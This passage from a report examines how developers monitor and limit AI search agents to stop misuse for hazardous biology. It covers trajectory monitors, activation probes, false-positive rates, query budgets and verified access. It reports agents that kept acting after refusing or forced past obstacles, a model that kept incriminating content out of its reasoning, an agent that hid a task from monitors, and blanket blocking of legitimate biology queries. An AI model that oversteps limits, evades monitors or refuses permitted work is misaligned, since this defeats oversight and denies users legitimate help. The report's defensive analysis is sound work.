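Judging a source is also hard when the request looks innocent. Nawal and colleagues tested a guard that read the request and the retrieved page together. It flagged 86% of pairs with a harmful request and none of 488 harmless pairs. But when the same risky pages came with a neutral request for a summary, it flagged only 35%. The guard relied mainly on the user's words, so it would probably perform poorly on a harmless task that led to dangerous material.

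Stricter guards can also hinder legitimate research. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a test of biology agents, found that they often refused routine tasks, and that refusal rates varied widely between providers. It also found that agents allowed to examine the biology of a request sometimes discovered threats that simpler filters had missed. A guard with more context might therefore catch more real threats without refusing more routine work.

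### What developers found in biology and chemistry

In 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and use a computer, as "High" capability in biology and chemistry. OpenAI gives a model this rating if it could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this, but applied the safeguards for that level as a precaution.

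By July 2026 the classification also covered inexpensive models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as High for biological and chemical risk. The outside evaluator SecureBio tested the largest one, Sol, with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes Sol as highly capable on all of SecureBio's biology benchmarks, with the highest scores of any model tested so far on three of them. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on biology tasks, found that models match or exceed experts on some of them.

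In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms because of its capabilities. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk biology tasks. Claude Mythos 5, which lacks those safeguards, is available to a small number of trusted partners. *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on the release, reports that Anthropic believes the model cannot replace human experts in developing biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could use it to develop such weapons.

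Anthropic also wrote in its launch announcement that models of this class pose a substantial risk of uplift to malicious actors, beyond what they could get from other sources such as search engines. This is compatible with the first conclusion, because a model can offer more than a search engine and still fall short of an expert. Trials with human participants are needed to measure how much people gain.

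These conclusions concern whole systems, so they don't show how much of the danger comes from search. Developers could measure this by testing models with and without search, as *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) did for harmless knowledge. It tested five leading models and found that web search raised their scores by 1.5 to 5.2 points. The gain could be much larger for hazardous knowledge if models know the common facts but not the obscure ones. Developers could run their dangerous-knowledge tests with no search, then with limits of one, five and twenty queries, to estimate roughly how the gain changes with the number of queries. They could do this without publishing any of the questions.

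*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific work, argues that a model's safety results in chat are not valid evidence of its safety as an agent with tools. It cites research in which browser agents attempted harmful tasks that the same models refused in chat.

### Whether harmless tasks turn harmful

If a request is harmful, dangerous details count as gain from the start, so researchers have to begin with harmless tasks to learn whether agents escalate on their own.

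Yu and colleagues gave one model 250 harmless prompts, with and without search, and scored its answers from 1 to 5, with higher scores for safer and more appropriate ones. The average was 4.39 without search and 4.45 with it, a difference well within the margin of error. This is reassuring about typical answers, but an average can hide rare failures. If one answer fell from 5 to 1, the average would drop by only 0.016, so several dangerous answers could go unnoticed. The prompts also weren't long research tasks, which would give an agent more opportunity to drift.

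*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) found that behavior can worsen within a run. Several agents refused a malicious request but later began to inspect files or make changes anyway. They kept planning because the software did not end the run after the refusal. Developers could prevent much of this by making a refusal stop the run. But here too, the request was malicious from the beginning.

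The best evidence of harmless tasks going wrong comes from agents that operate computers. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) describes benchmarks with innocent instructions. In these, an agent might, for example, change a security setting for everyone when it only needed to change it for one user. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 worked on long everyday tasks and, when blocked, tended to force their way past the obstacle instead of asking for help.

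In those cases, agents overstepped their limits because they met an obstacle, not because they had found something dangerous and sought more of it. A search agent might similarly turn to leaked or private sources if ordinary ones failed to answer a question. Newer models may be better at avoiding such behavior. In its September 2026 safety overview, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra behaved more responsibly when browsing and doing workplace tasks, including when the harm arose from the context rather than the user's request.

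None of these studies reports how the danger of an agent's queries changes from one query to the next. Zhan and colleagues labelled each query as safe or unsafe, so they could calculate the share of unsafe queries, but only at each of the first three positions.

Researchers could test longer runs without dangerous material by declaring a harmless subject off limits, such as the secret recipe of an invented soft drink. They would ask some agents for a long history of the company that makes the drink and others for the recipe, then record when each agent first searched for the recipe. If agents in the first group often searched for it, their searches would be drifting toward the forbidden subject though nobody had asked for it. The test could not show whether the same agents would refrain from searching for real hazards, because their safety training covers weapons and not soft drinks.

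## Benchmarks and deployed systems that monitor whole runs

In tests, monitors that read whole runs separate harmful runs from harmless ones quite well, but they are much worse at flagging a run at the right moment. Harmful runs are also so rare in ordinary traffic that even a good monitor would flag mostly innocent people. Developers use these monitors anyway, because some misuse can be seen only across many requests. Customers have objected to the data storage this requires, and developers have had to redesign how the data is stored.

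### From scores to flags

A trajectory-level monitor is usually a second AI model that reads a run while it is under way. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a monitor by what it reads, when it gives a score and how it produces the score. The paper's monitors rate suspicion from 1 to 10. The developer sets a threshold, and the monitor flags the run at the first score that reaches it. The software can then block the run or send it to a person for review.

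Suppose the soft-drink recipe from the test proposed earlier is off limits. The table gives made-up scores from two monitors, one that reads only the current query and one that reads everything so far.

| Query | Score for the query alone | Score for the run so far |
|---|---|---|
| History of the drinks company | 1 | 1 |
| Ingredients listed on early labels | 2 | 2 |
| What suppliers delivered to the factory | 2 | 5 |
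| Amount of each ingredient per batch | 6 | 9 |

With a threshold of 7, the monitor that reads single queries flags nothing, and the monitor that reads the whole run flags the fourth query. With a threshold of 5, the second monitor would flag the run one query sooner, but it would also flag a historian who asked the same three questions for a book about the factory.

A monitor can flag a run only at the points where it gives a score. If it scores only the agent's messages, it can't flag a request until the agent has responded. If it also scores the user's messages, it can flag a request before the agent acts, even one the agent would have refused.

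Monitors also differ in what they store. The simplest store nothing, and many others reread the whole run so far each time they give a score. For a run of N messages with ℓ tokens each (tokens are the word fragments that models process), reading every message once takes Nℓ tokens, while rereading the run so far after every message takes ℓN(N + 1)/2. With 40 messages of 500 tokens each, the totals are 20,000 and 410,000 tokens.

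Giving a monitor more history isn't always enough, either. Pramod and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Hills, Caspary and Stickland in which an agent spread a hidden task over several changes to a program. Monitors that simply read more history missed it, and only one that tracked growing suspicion caught it.

### A benchmark that scores timing

Pramod and colleagues tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 runs. In some runs, a user splits a harmful goal into three to thirteen requests that each look innocent. In others, an attacker hides the harmful instruction in something the agent reads, such as an email (prompt injection). The benchmark also includes harmless runs and runs in which the agent refuses.

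The main measure of detection is AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. Suppose the highest scores in three harmful runs are 9, 7 and 4, and those in three harmless runs are 6, 3 and 2. The harmful run scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC doesn't depend on the threshold, on how rare harmful runs are, or on when the monitor raised its score.

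To measure timing, Pramod and colleagues defined a harm window, which opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when the agent takes the step that carries out the overall goal. In the soft-drink search, the window might open with the query about suppliers and close with the one about amounts. A monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window. When the harm was split over several requests, the window was typically ten messages long.

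The table shows results for five of the monitors, all run on the same mid-sized open model, Gemma 4. The two middle columns give each monitor's best results while flagging at most 10% of harmless runs, and the thresholds may differ between the two columns.

| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC, split requests | Harmful runs flagged | Flagged inside the window | AUC, prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
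| The agent's latest message only | 0.904 | 78% | 33% | 0.921 |
| The whole run, judging the tasks together | 0.960 | 96% | 17% | 0.521 |
| The whole run, judging the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% | 0.985 |
| Quotes picked from the run by a first model | 0.953 | 93% | 50% | 0.990 |
| User and tool messages, with a basic 2025 prompt | 0.945 | 94% | 14% | 0.511 |

The monitor that read only the latest message did surprisingly well, probably because the agents often took openly harmful steps several requests before the last one and announced what they were doing. Reading the whole run still cut the share of harmful runs missed from 22% to 4–6%.

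The prompt-injection results are especially relevant to search agents. In the harmless runs of that test, the agent read the same malicious instruction as in the harmful runs but ignored it. Monitors that judged the conversation's content could hardly tell harmless runs from harmful ones, while monitors that judged the agent's actions did so almost perfectly. An agent researching a sensitive subject will come across dangerous pages in honest work too, so a monitor needs to judge what the agent does with them.

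### Flags that come too early

Nearly all the badly timed flags on split requests came before the window opened. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of these early flags and found that many fell on preparatory steps that did no direct harm, and in one case nothing harmful had happened. Counting flags up to four messages early as well timed raised the share of well-timed flags by 14 to 27 percentage points, so many flags were only slightly early. But the best result of 50% is optimistic, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same runs they tested on. When they chose it on separate runs, Gemma's timing scores fell by about 12 points on average.

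It's debatable whether an early flag is a mistake. If the danger lies in knowledge, early is better than late, because nobody can take back a fact the user has already read. But a reviewer at that point sees only preparation, which may look just like honest work, and may dismiss the flag and let the run continue. If the software blocks runs automatically, it does so based on a guess about what comes next.

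A monitor may have a little more time to stop a search agent than to stop the agents in this benchmark. Once an agent has sent stolen data to someone, a monitor can't prevent the harm. When a search agent retrieves a hazardous page, the user often can't read it until the agent writes its answer, so a monitor could still step in after the last query. That works only if the product hides retrieved pages from the user until the agent answers.

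The monitors also often treated refusals as suspicious. When the agent refused just as it would otherwise have started to cause harm, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of runs on most models. One that judged the whole conversation typically gave the refusals a suspicion score of 8 or 9 out of 10. A refused request may be worth recording because it shows what the user wanted, but a monitor that treats a refusal like a harmful answer will overstate how much harm the agent does.

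A single model wrote all the agents' messages and invented the results of their tool calls, and language models labelled where the harm began. A second model relabelled 40 runs and chose exactly the same message in 67.5% of them, so some of the timing errors may be errors in the labels. Pramod and colleagues also caution that good scores here don't show how a monitor would perform against someone deliberately trying to evade it.

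### Small monitors that follow a conversation

The runs with split requests build on a 2025 paper by Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues, *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks in LLMs with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*. A sequential monitor reads requests in order and, after each one, estimates the chance that the requests so far serve a harmful goal. Pramod and colleagues report that Chen's group found such monitors work well even when they run on cheap models.

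The 2026 benchmark largely confirms this for split requests. Two monitors that read the whole run kept an AUC of at least 0.90 on a model with 2 billion parameters. Prompt injection was harder for small models. The monitor that judged the agent's actions had an AUC of 0.98 on a 27-billion-parameter model, but 0.81 on the smallest one.

Chen's group credited a monitor for any flag at or before the request that completed the harmful goal, so even a flag on the first request counted as a success. Monitors using the group's prompts can therefore do well by that standard and badly on the harm window. The standard suits a developer who mainly wants to stop the goal from being completed, but it is much less suitable for one who has to justify each intervention.

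### Reading the model's internal activity

A developer can monitor a language model without running a second one by using the activity inside the first. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) built an activation probe, a small classifier with about 350,000 parameters, for Reflection AI's model Beam. The probe reads Beam's internal activity at every token, updates a compact memory of the conversation and produces a harm score. Running it on an extra graphics processor reduced Beam's output by only 0.6% with 64 users at once.

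The researchers divided conversations into segments, each containing one request, action or explanation, and had a language model label each segment. They trained the probe on about a million labeled segments and compared it with several text monitors, including one based on Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. For each monitor, they set thresholds intended to flag at most 5% or 1% of harmless runs.

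| Result on the test runs | Probe, 5% setting | Kimi K3, 5% setting | Probe, 1% setting | Kimi K3, 1% setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful segments caught | 93.1% | 72.7% | 65.0% | 27.7% |
| Harmless segments flagged | 10.8% | 7.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Harmful runs caught | 94.1% | 92.6% | 80.2% | 64.9% |
| Harmless runs flagged | 5.4% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 1.2% |

At the 5% setting, the probe caught many more harmful segments but hardly more harmful runs, so its main advantage was in locating the harm. It also flagged more segments labeled harmless, but most of these were in harmful runs, and when the researchers inspected them, many seemed to contain harm that the labels had missed. At the 1% setting, which is closer to what a large service could tolerate, the probe was also clearly better at catching harmful runs. Part of its lead may come from specialized training, since Kimi K3 is a general-purpose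 model that had only a written policy to follow.

The probe's first flag fell on the first harmful segment in 56% of harmful runs. It came earlier in 10% and later in 28%, and the probe missed the remaining 6%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the benchmark's, because a flag after the first harmful segment could still fall inside a harm window.

Alfano and colleagues found that probes trained with one label per run were slightly better at recognizing harmful runs, but much worse at locating the harm, than otherwise identical probes trained with labels for segments. A developer who wants to ban accounts might therefore prefer labels for whole runs, while one who wants to interrupt an agent at the right moment needs labels for segments.

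All of this concerns cyber misuse. The probe has not been shown to detect a search for biological knowledge. Alfano and colleagues leave biological weapons to future work and think that domain will need its own training data, policies and tests. Biology may also be harder to monitor, because a cyberattack involves commands that a monitor can recognize, whereas someone looking for hazardous knowledge may only read.

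### Why most flags would be wrong

Suppose a service handles a million runs, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of harmful runs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It will flag 9 harmful runs and about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 1,100 is correct. In general, if p is the share of runs that are harmful, d the share of those that the monitor catches and f the false-positive rate, then

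share of flags that are correct = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

At ten minutes per flag, a person would need about 1,700 hours, or most of a working year, to review the 10,000 false flags. The benchmark's 10% false-positive rate would produce about 100,000 false flags. For half the flags to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 111,000 harmless runs.

A second check would help. If it kept 90% of the harmful runs and cleared 99% of the harmless ones, reviewers would have about 8 harmful runs and 100 harmless ones to read. But the first check would already have flagged these harmless runs as dangerous, so the second would probably clear fewer than 99% of them.

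Combining flags by account can be even more effective. Suppose every account makes ten runs and all ten harmful runs come from one account. If false flags were random, only about 11 of the 99,999 harmless accounts would get three or more. Reviewers using that threshold would check about a dozen accounts, almost certainly including the harmful one. But false flags aren't random. A vaccine laboratory may trigger the monitor every day, so account review mostly removes chance errors and still flags people whose honest work looks dangerous.

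The false-positive rate also depends on who uses the service. At its 5% setting, Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions but 6.9% of the harmless runs in their deployment data. A rate measured on one group of users could therefore be wrong by a factor of ten for another.

### What developers deploy

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several layers of protection: the model's refusals, monitors that run alongside it, and later investigation of accounts. In biology, OpenAI is less worried about a single answer getting past one layer, because it expects an attacker to need repeated, tailored help over many steps. In cybersecurity, it assumes that someone could combine permissible steps from different sessions, accounts and products into something harmful. Under both assumptions, the sequence of requests matters more than any single request.

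For higher-risk accounts, OpenAI's model also refuses a wider range of cyber requests, and its monitors take in more context. OpenAI has trained a stricter setting for biology too. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) adds that the company has used activation classifiers to detect cyber abuse since GPT-5.6, so probes of this general kind are already in commercial use.

The same announcement warns that the checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity and long-running agent tasks. Long runs are at greater risk because monitors check them more often. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a run with 40 checks would have about a 4% chance of at least one.

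Some monitors also read the model's written reasoning, mainly to catch the model itself acting without permission. This reasoning may be becoming less reliable as evidence. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information in it. A search agent would find it harder to keep its queries out of the record, because it has to send them to a search engine to get results.

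Anthropic's classifiers check every request to Claude Fable 5, and when one flags a biology request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 5, answers instead. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. It retrained the classifier in August 2026, which cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

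This makes false positives less harmful, because a student whose question triggers the classifier still gets an answer. A developer can therefore accept more of them than it could if every flag blocked the user. Professional biologists lose the most, since Anthropic says Fable 5 isn't yet usable for their research. The company is developing separate access for verified researchers.

Review across sessions is still needed alongside checks on individual requests. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, so the company has to keep data long enough to connect them. The review in which Anthropic found worrying biological research on its service would have been difficult without stored data.

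### The privacy objection

When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, it began to keep business customers' data for 30 days, though many had contracts under which it kept nothing. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned that using the new models overrode such agreements, with no way to opt out. Banks, law firms and drug companies may hold information that only certain people are allowed to see, so a promise to look at it responsibly doesn't solve their problem.

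Anthropic replied that it would not train models on the data, logged all human access, and deleted the data after 30 days in almost all cases. In September it announced a system in which customers can store the data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Automated systems search a rolling window of activity for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological weapons capabilities. They send flags to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee has to review them.

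OpenAI had announced a similar system in August. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks for patterns across related interactions. The content is either stored by the customer or encrypted under the customer's keys, and OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a suspected problem. OpenAI's API terms now list this option, but they also let the company exclude some models from zero retention.

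The two companies therefore agree that someone has to store the data, and disagree only about who holds it and who may look at it. Leaving review to the customer should work well against a stolen password or a rogue employee, but less well if the customer's own management is the problem. OpenAI's version gives the developer a signal it can act on, but the developer's staff have to decide on enforcement without seeing what the customer wrote, unless the customer shares it.

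Until its new system is ready, Anthropic lets eligible customers use its Fable models without data retention for their own internal applications. By Anthropic's own argument, this makes it less able to detect misuse spread over many sessions. The company may reasonably consider these customers low-risk, but the arrangement shows that commercial pressure can limit monitoring even when a developer thinks monitoring is necessary.

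Individual users get less protection. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that the June policy still applies to subscribers who aren't enterprise customers. OpenAI's system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medical condition may have as much reason for privacy as a bank, but has much less power to negotiate for it.

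### What foraging signals could add

Foraging theory suggests that, besides the content of a run, a monitor could track whether queries are narrowing, where their new words come from and whether the agent keeps searching after poor results. None of the monitors that Pramod and colleagues describe uses these measures. The probe that Alfano and colleagues built may have learned something related, but they did not examine whether it had. Neither study shows whether foraging measures would improve the detection of misuse.

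To be useful, a signal has to be much more common in harmful runs than in harmless ones. We can calculate its effect with

new odds = old odds × (share of harmful runs with the signal / share of harmless runs with it)

In the earlier example, the monitor flagged 9 harmful runs for every 10,000 harmless ones. At the rate in the DeepResearchGym log, about 89% of harmless ten-query runs would contain at least one narrowing step. Flagging only the runs that contain one would therefore raise the ratio to just about 10 harmful runs per 10,000 harmless ones, even if every harmful run contained one. A signal ten times as common in harmful runs as in harmless ones would still leave 111 false flags for each correct one.

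Borrowed words might be more useful for deciding how to respond to a flag. If a worrying term in a query first appeared in a web page, the developer could remove that page from the results. If the user typed it, the request needs attention. If it appeared in neither, it probably came from the model's memory. A monitor would need the retrieved pages to tell these cases apart. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) already recommends logging the retrieved documents and their ranks to catch malicious instructions hidden in the documents.

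Foraging measures might also ease the privacy problem. A customer's own software could calculate how often an agent narrowed or repeated its queries and send the developer those numbers without the text of the queries. But the developer could learn little from the numbers without some indication of the subject.

Persistence is the most promising of these measures in theory. Someone who wants only a general history of the soft-drink company has no reason to keep looking for the recipe after several failed queries, so continued searching for one restricted item could reveal the user's goal better than a single query. But the agent, not the user, often decides whether to continue. Many of the models tested with a failing source kept querying it on harmless questions until they reached their limit. A monitor would have to compare each run with the same model's usual behavior on similar harmless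 tasks, and developers would have to measure that behavior again for each new model they released.

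## Rate limits and query budgets

Monitors have to read what people write, which customers objected to. Developers can also limit queries, and most limits don't require reading them. A rate limit restricts how many queries a user or agent can make per minute or hour. A total cap restricts how many they can make in one run or from one account. Only a sensitivity budget requires the developer to judge what a query is about. It deducts points for each query, more for sensitive subjects, and ends the search when the points run out.

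The search for the soft-drink recipe had four queries. A rate limit of one query a minute would stretch the search over a few minutes. A cap of three queries would stop it before the question about amounts, but would also stop a search for sandwich recipes after three queries. A sensitivity budget might assign 0 points to the query about the company's history, 1 to the ingredients on the labels, 3 to the suppliers' deliveries and 6 to the amounts. An agent with a budget of 8 points could make the first three queries but not the fourth, which would bring its total to 10.

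### What the theorem implies for delays and caps

In the lighthouse example, the best stay at each source was about 3.9 queries. Suppose a rate limit makes every query take k times as long, including the queries needed to reach a new source. A stay of t queries now takes kt units of time, and switching takes kT. Charnov's condition becomes

g′(t)/k = g(t) / (kt + kT)

The k cancels, so the best stay is still 3.9 queries, but the researcher collects facts more slowly. If a query used to take one minute and now takes three, the rate falls from 0.92 facts per minute to 0.31.

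The result changes if the delay affects the search for new sources but not the reading of pages within them. Only switching sources then takes longer, so the theorem predicts longer stays at each one. A developer who slowed only the search engine would therefore give agents a reason to read more of each website.

How much a delay matters depends on the searcher's deadline. At 60 queries an hour, a searcher can still make 1,440 in a day. Someone with months to work loses little, while a student with an essay due tomorrow may lose a lot. The best argument for delay is probably that it gives reviewers time. Ordinary agents usually query again within a minute, so a run of 40 queries may be over before anyone has looked at a flag. At one query every five minutes, the same run would take more than three hours.

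A cap on total queries cuts off the end of the gain curve, where each query yields the fewest facts. If there is only one lighthouse source and the agent needs two queries to reach it, the agent can collect 8.6 facts with a cap of 12 queries and 5.5 with a cap of 6, so halving the cap reduces the total by just over a third. The reduction is less than half because the curve flattens as the agent keeps querying the same source. If there are plenty of fresh sources that don't overlap, an agent with 12 queries can visit two of them and collect 11 facts, so halving the cap halves the total. Real searches probably fall between these two cases.

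A cap on queries would matter more if agents tended to find the most important piece of information last. It may also change how agents search, since some of the models tested on a failing source kept searching until whatever deadline they were given.

The diet model gives the most useful prediction for a sensitivity budget. An agent that knows how many points each query uses should use its points where it gains most per point. An agent researching a general history of the drinks company should therefore avoid the high-point queries, while one looking for the recipe should save its points for them. The budget would then be much better at discouraging accidental drift than at discouraging a deliberate search.

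All of these are consequences of the model. Researchers don't appear to have measured any of them on searches for hazardous knowledge.

### How many questions a private database can answer

The closest established theory concerns statistical databases, which hold private records but allow only queries about groups. Suppose a lighthouse society won't disclose whether any one member has paid the annual fee, but will say how many people in any group have. Someone can find out whether Jones has paid by asking for the count among all 1,000 members, then the count among all members except Jones, and subtracting.

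The society could add a small error to every count. In *Revealing information while preserving privacy*, Dinur and Nissim (2003) represented the database as a string of n zeros and ones and assumed that no answer is off by more than E. They proved that, despite these errors, someone who could ask about every possible group could reconstruct almost the entire string.

The attacker looks for any list of zeros and ones that fits every answer to within E. This list may mark some members as unpaid who have in fact paid. The true count for that group and the list's count of zero are both within E of the society's answer, so the group has at most 2E members. By the same argument, the list wrongly marks at most 2E members as paid, so it is wrong about at most 4E members in total. If E is 10, that is at most 40 of the 1,000 members.

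Nobody could ask about all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ groups, but Dinur and Nissim also proved that a feasible number of queries is enough if the errors are much smaller than the square root of n. *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020) notes that the queries in this attack are random, not tailored by the attacker. A filter for suspicious questions would therefore find none, because the danger comes entirely from the number of answers.

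A database owner can add more noise as the number of answers grows, or limit the number of answers. Dwork and Nissim write in *Privacy-Preserving Datamining on Vertically Partitioned Databases* that the noise needed makes the data almost useless unless the total number of queries grows more slowly than the database. They add that such a cap on queries becomes realistic for very large databases.

Despite these results, some databases may be hard to reconstruct. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) points out that many different databases may fit the same published statistics, in which case the attacker can't tell which one is real.

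Dinur and Nissim's work was part of the motivation for differential privacy, according to *Privacy-accuracy trade-offs in noisy digital exposure notifications* (2020). The idea is that what people can learn from a database should hardly depend on any single record. Formally, a method of answering has privacy loss ε if, for any two databases D and D′ that differ in one record and any set A of possible answers,

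P(answer in A | D) ≤ e^ε × P(answer in A | D′)

The losses from successive answers add up, so the owner can set a limit on the total in advance, called a privacy budget, and stop answering when it is reached. With a budget of 1 and a loss of 0.1 per answer, the society could answer ten questions. The contents of one member's record could then make any set of answers at most about 2.7 times as likely.

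### Why this theory transfers poorly to the web

A privacy budget is a sensitivity budget with a sound basis for how much it deducts for each query, because the owner can calculate the privacy loss from each answer without knowing who is asking or why. Several of the conditions that make this calculation possible are missing for hazardous knowledge.

The society holds the only copy of its records and can blur every answer. A search provider controls only one route to the information that a search agent collects, because most of that information is public. Adding errors to web pages would also harm everyone who relies on them.

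The society also knows exactly which records it has to protect, one for each member. Nobody can write a similar list for hazardous knowledge, because the danger may come from a combination that no one has made yet. A detailed list would itself be hazardous. Without one, the developer has to guess how much of the budget each query should use, and the right amount changes as the searcher collects other pieces of knowledge.

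Differential privacy also protects the wrong kind of fact. It hides information about individuals but deliberately reveals general truths, such as a finding that lighthouse keepers tend to have poor hearing. Hazardous knowledge is mostly general truths about how something works or how to do it, so a system could satisfy the formal definition of differential privacy and still reveal all of it.

The importance of the total number of queries does carry over. Dinur and Nissim's theorems don't depend on how fast queries are made, so a database that answers one question a day eventually reveals the same information as a faster one. If hazardous searches work similarly, a rate limit without a cap on the total or a review can only delay the result.

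### The limits that developers publish

According to Anthropic's *Rate limits* page, the limits are meant to mitigate misuse and manage capacity. A customer's tier determines its limits on requests per minute and monthly spending. In the Start tier, an organization can send up to 4,000 requests a minute to the Claude Fable models and spend up to $500 a month. In the Scale tier, those limits rise to 13,000 requests and $200,000. New organizations may start with lower limits while they build up a history, which Anthropic describes as part of its fraud and abuse prevention.

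According to Anthropic's *Web search tool* page, 1,000 searches cost $10, on top of the charge for the text the model processes. Developers can cap the number of searches per turn, and failed searches count toward the cap. Questions about a single fact typically take one to three searches, while comparisons can take ten or more. Anthropic slows searches in large batch jobs to protect shared capacity.

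These limits are far too loose to interrupt a single hazardous search. Forty searches cost 40 cents in search fees, and $500 would pay for up to 50,000 if there were no charge for text. The limits could hinder someone trying to run thousands of agents from a new account. They restrict requests, text and spending regardless of how sensitive the queries are, so they are not sensitivity budgets.

### Verified access

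Developers have mostly handled sensitive requests by checking who the user is. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) argues for this approach because a system that sees only the text of an ambiguous request will refuse some legitimate users and help some bad actors. The paper proposes detecting such requests and then checking the user's real-world context before deciding whether to help.

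Both OpenAI and Anthropic now run programs of this kind for biology. An organization that applies through OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* must prove its identity and show that the research fits its institutional mission. It may use the models only for purposes OpenAI has approved, and must report suspected misuse or unauthorized access within 24 hours. OpenAI has a separate life sciences model, GPT-Rosalind, which it has offered to eligible organizations worldwide since September 2026, according to an update to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

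Anthropic improved Fable 5's biology safeguards in August and has since opened its Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives life scientists looser safeguards for biology. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, Anthropic offers its most capable model for biology and cybersecurity only to organizations it has vetted.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, is a detailed example of such vetting. It has three tiers, and Anthropic works with the US government to review every applicant for the highest. Anthropic considers an organization's work, whom the work is for, and the risk that someone could divert the capabilities or compel access to them. By default, customers must let Anthropic retain data so that it can monitor for misuse.

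Verification changes what a model will answer more than how many queries a user can send. On Anthropic's Max subscription, for example, a verified user's use of Mythos 5.1 and Fable counts toward the same weekly allowance. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* allows more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but the models still block weaponization content, and OpenAI still monitors for abuse.

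Verified users also have more access to lose. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw a grant, and OpenAI can suspend or end access without a refund. In September 2026, Fox Business reported in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* that Anthropic had banned accounts over biological research it found worrying. The people behind that research were working scientists, so checking scientific credentials alone would not have excluded them, but checking their location and institution might have.

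### The costs for legitimate heavy users

A low cap would mostly affect honest users. In the DeepResearchGym log, about 5% of sessions had more than ten queries. If a service with a million runs had the same share, a cap of ten would cut off about 50,000 of them to interrupt at most the ten harmful runs in the earlier example. Many of the 50,000 would be the thorough research that makes search agents useful. A developer could avoid some of this disruption by checking runs more closely at the tenth query instead of stopping them, but it would then need a monitor again.

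Scientists often need higher limits than other users. In *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026), Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, some with five times the standard usage limits. The company therefore wants researchers to search more, and a strict safety cap would conflict with that aim.

A sensitivity budget would burden people in a few fields more than everyone else. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To develop it, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Nearly every query in such a project could count heavily against the budget if the system weights queries by subject rather than purpose. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

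Verified access reduces these burdens for established institutions but helps everyone else much less. OpenAI's special access program is for select institutions that already have service agreements with it. Anthropic's cyber program accepts individuals, but only for one of its three tiers. A retired biologist, or a student at a small college that isn't enrolled, may have a good reason to search but no organization to vouch for it.

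### Models that people run themselves

A provider's limits apply only to the service it runs. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model privately, because the developer publishes its parameters. The developer then can't count that user's queries, check their identity or withdraw their access.

If the private agent searches the web, though, the search provider still sees its queries. The provider can set a rate limit or a cap regardless of which model wrote the queries, and it could in principle enforce a sensitivity budget. If users need an account to search, the provider can also review their activity across runs.

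The search provider has less information than the company running the model would. Like DeepResearchGym, it receives the queries but not the user's request, the agent's reasoning or the final answer. A strict search provider would therefore probably flag more innocent people than a strict model provider. Without user accounts, it might have to count queries by IP address, which many people can share.

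Search limits also can't affect harmful details that come from the model's memory, as many did in the experiments by Nawal and colleagues. The limits matter most for facts that a model has to look up, and the number of queries it takes to find those facts doesn't measure how much they would help a real person.

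## Human trials of uplift and how to design them

Researchers measure uplift by giving AI to some people, withholding it from others and comparing the results. Two trials published in February 2026 seem to contradict each other. In one, novices answered biology questions much better with AI. In the other, novices in a laboratory were no more likely to finish a difficult workflow with it.

### The laboratory trial

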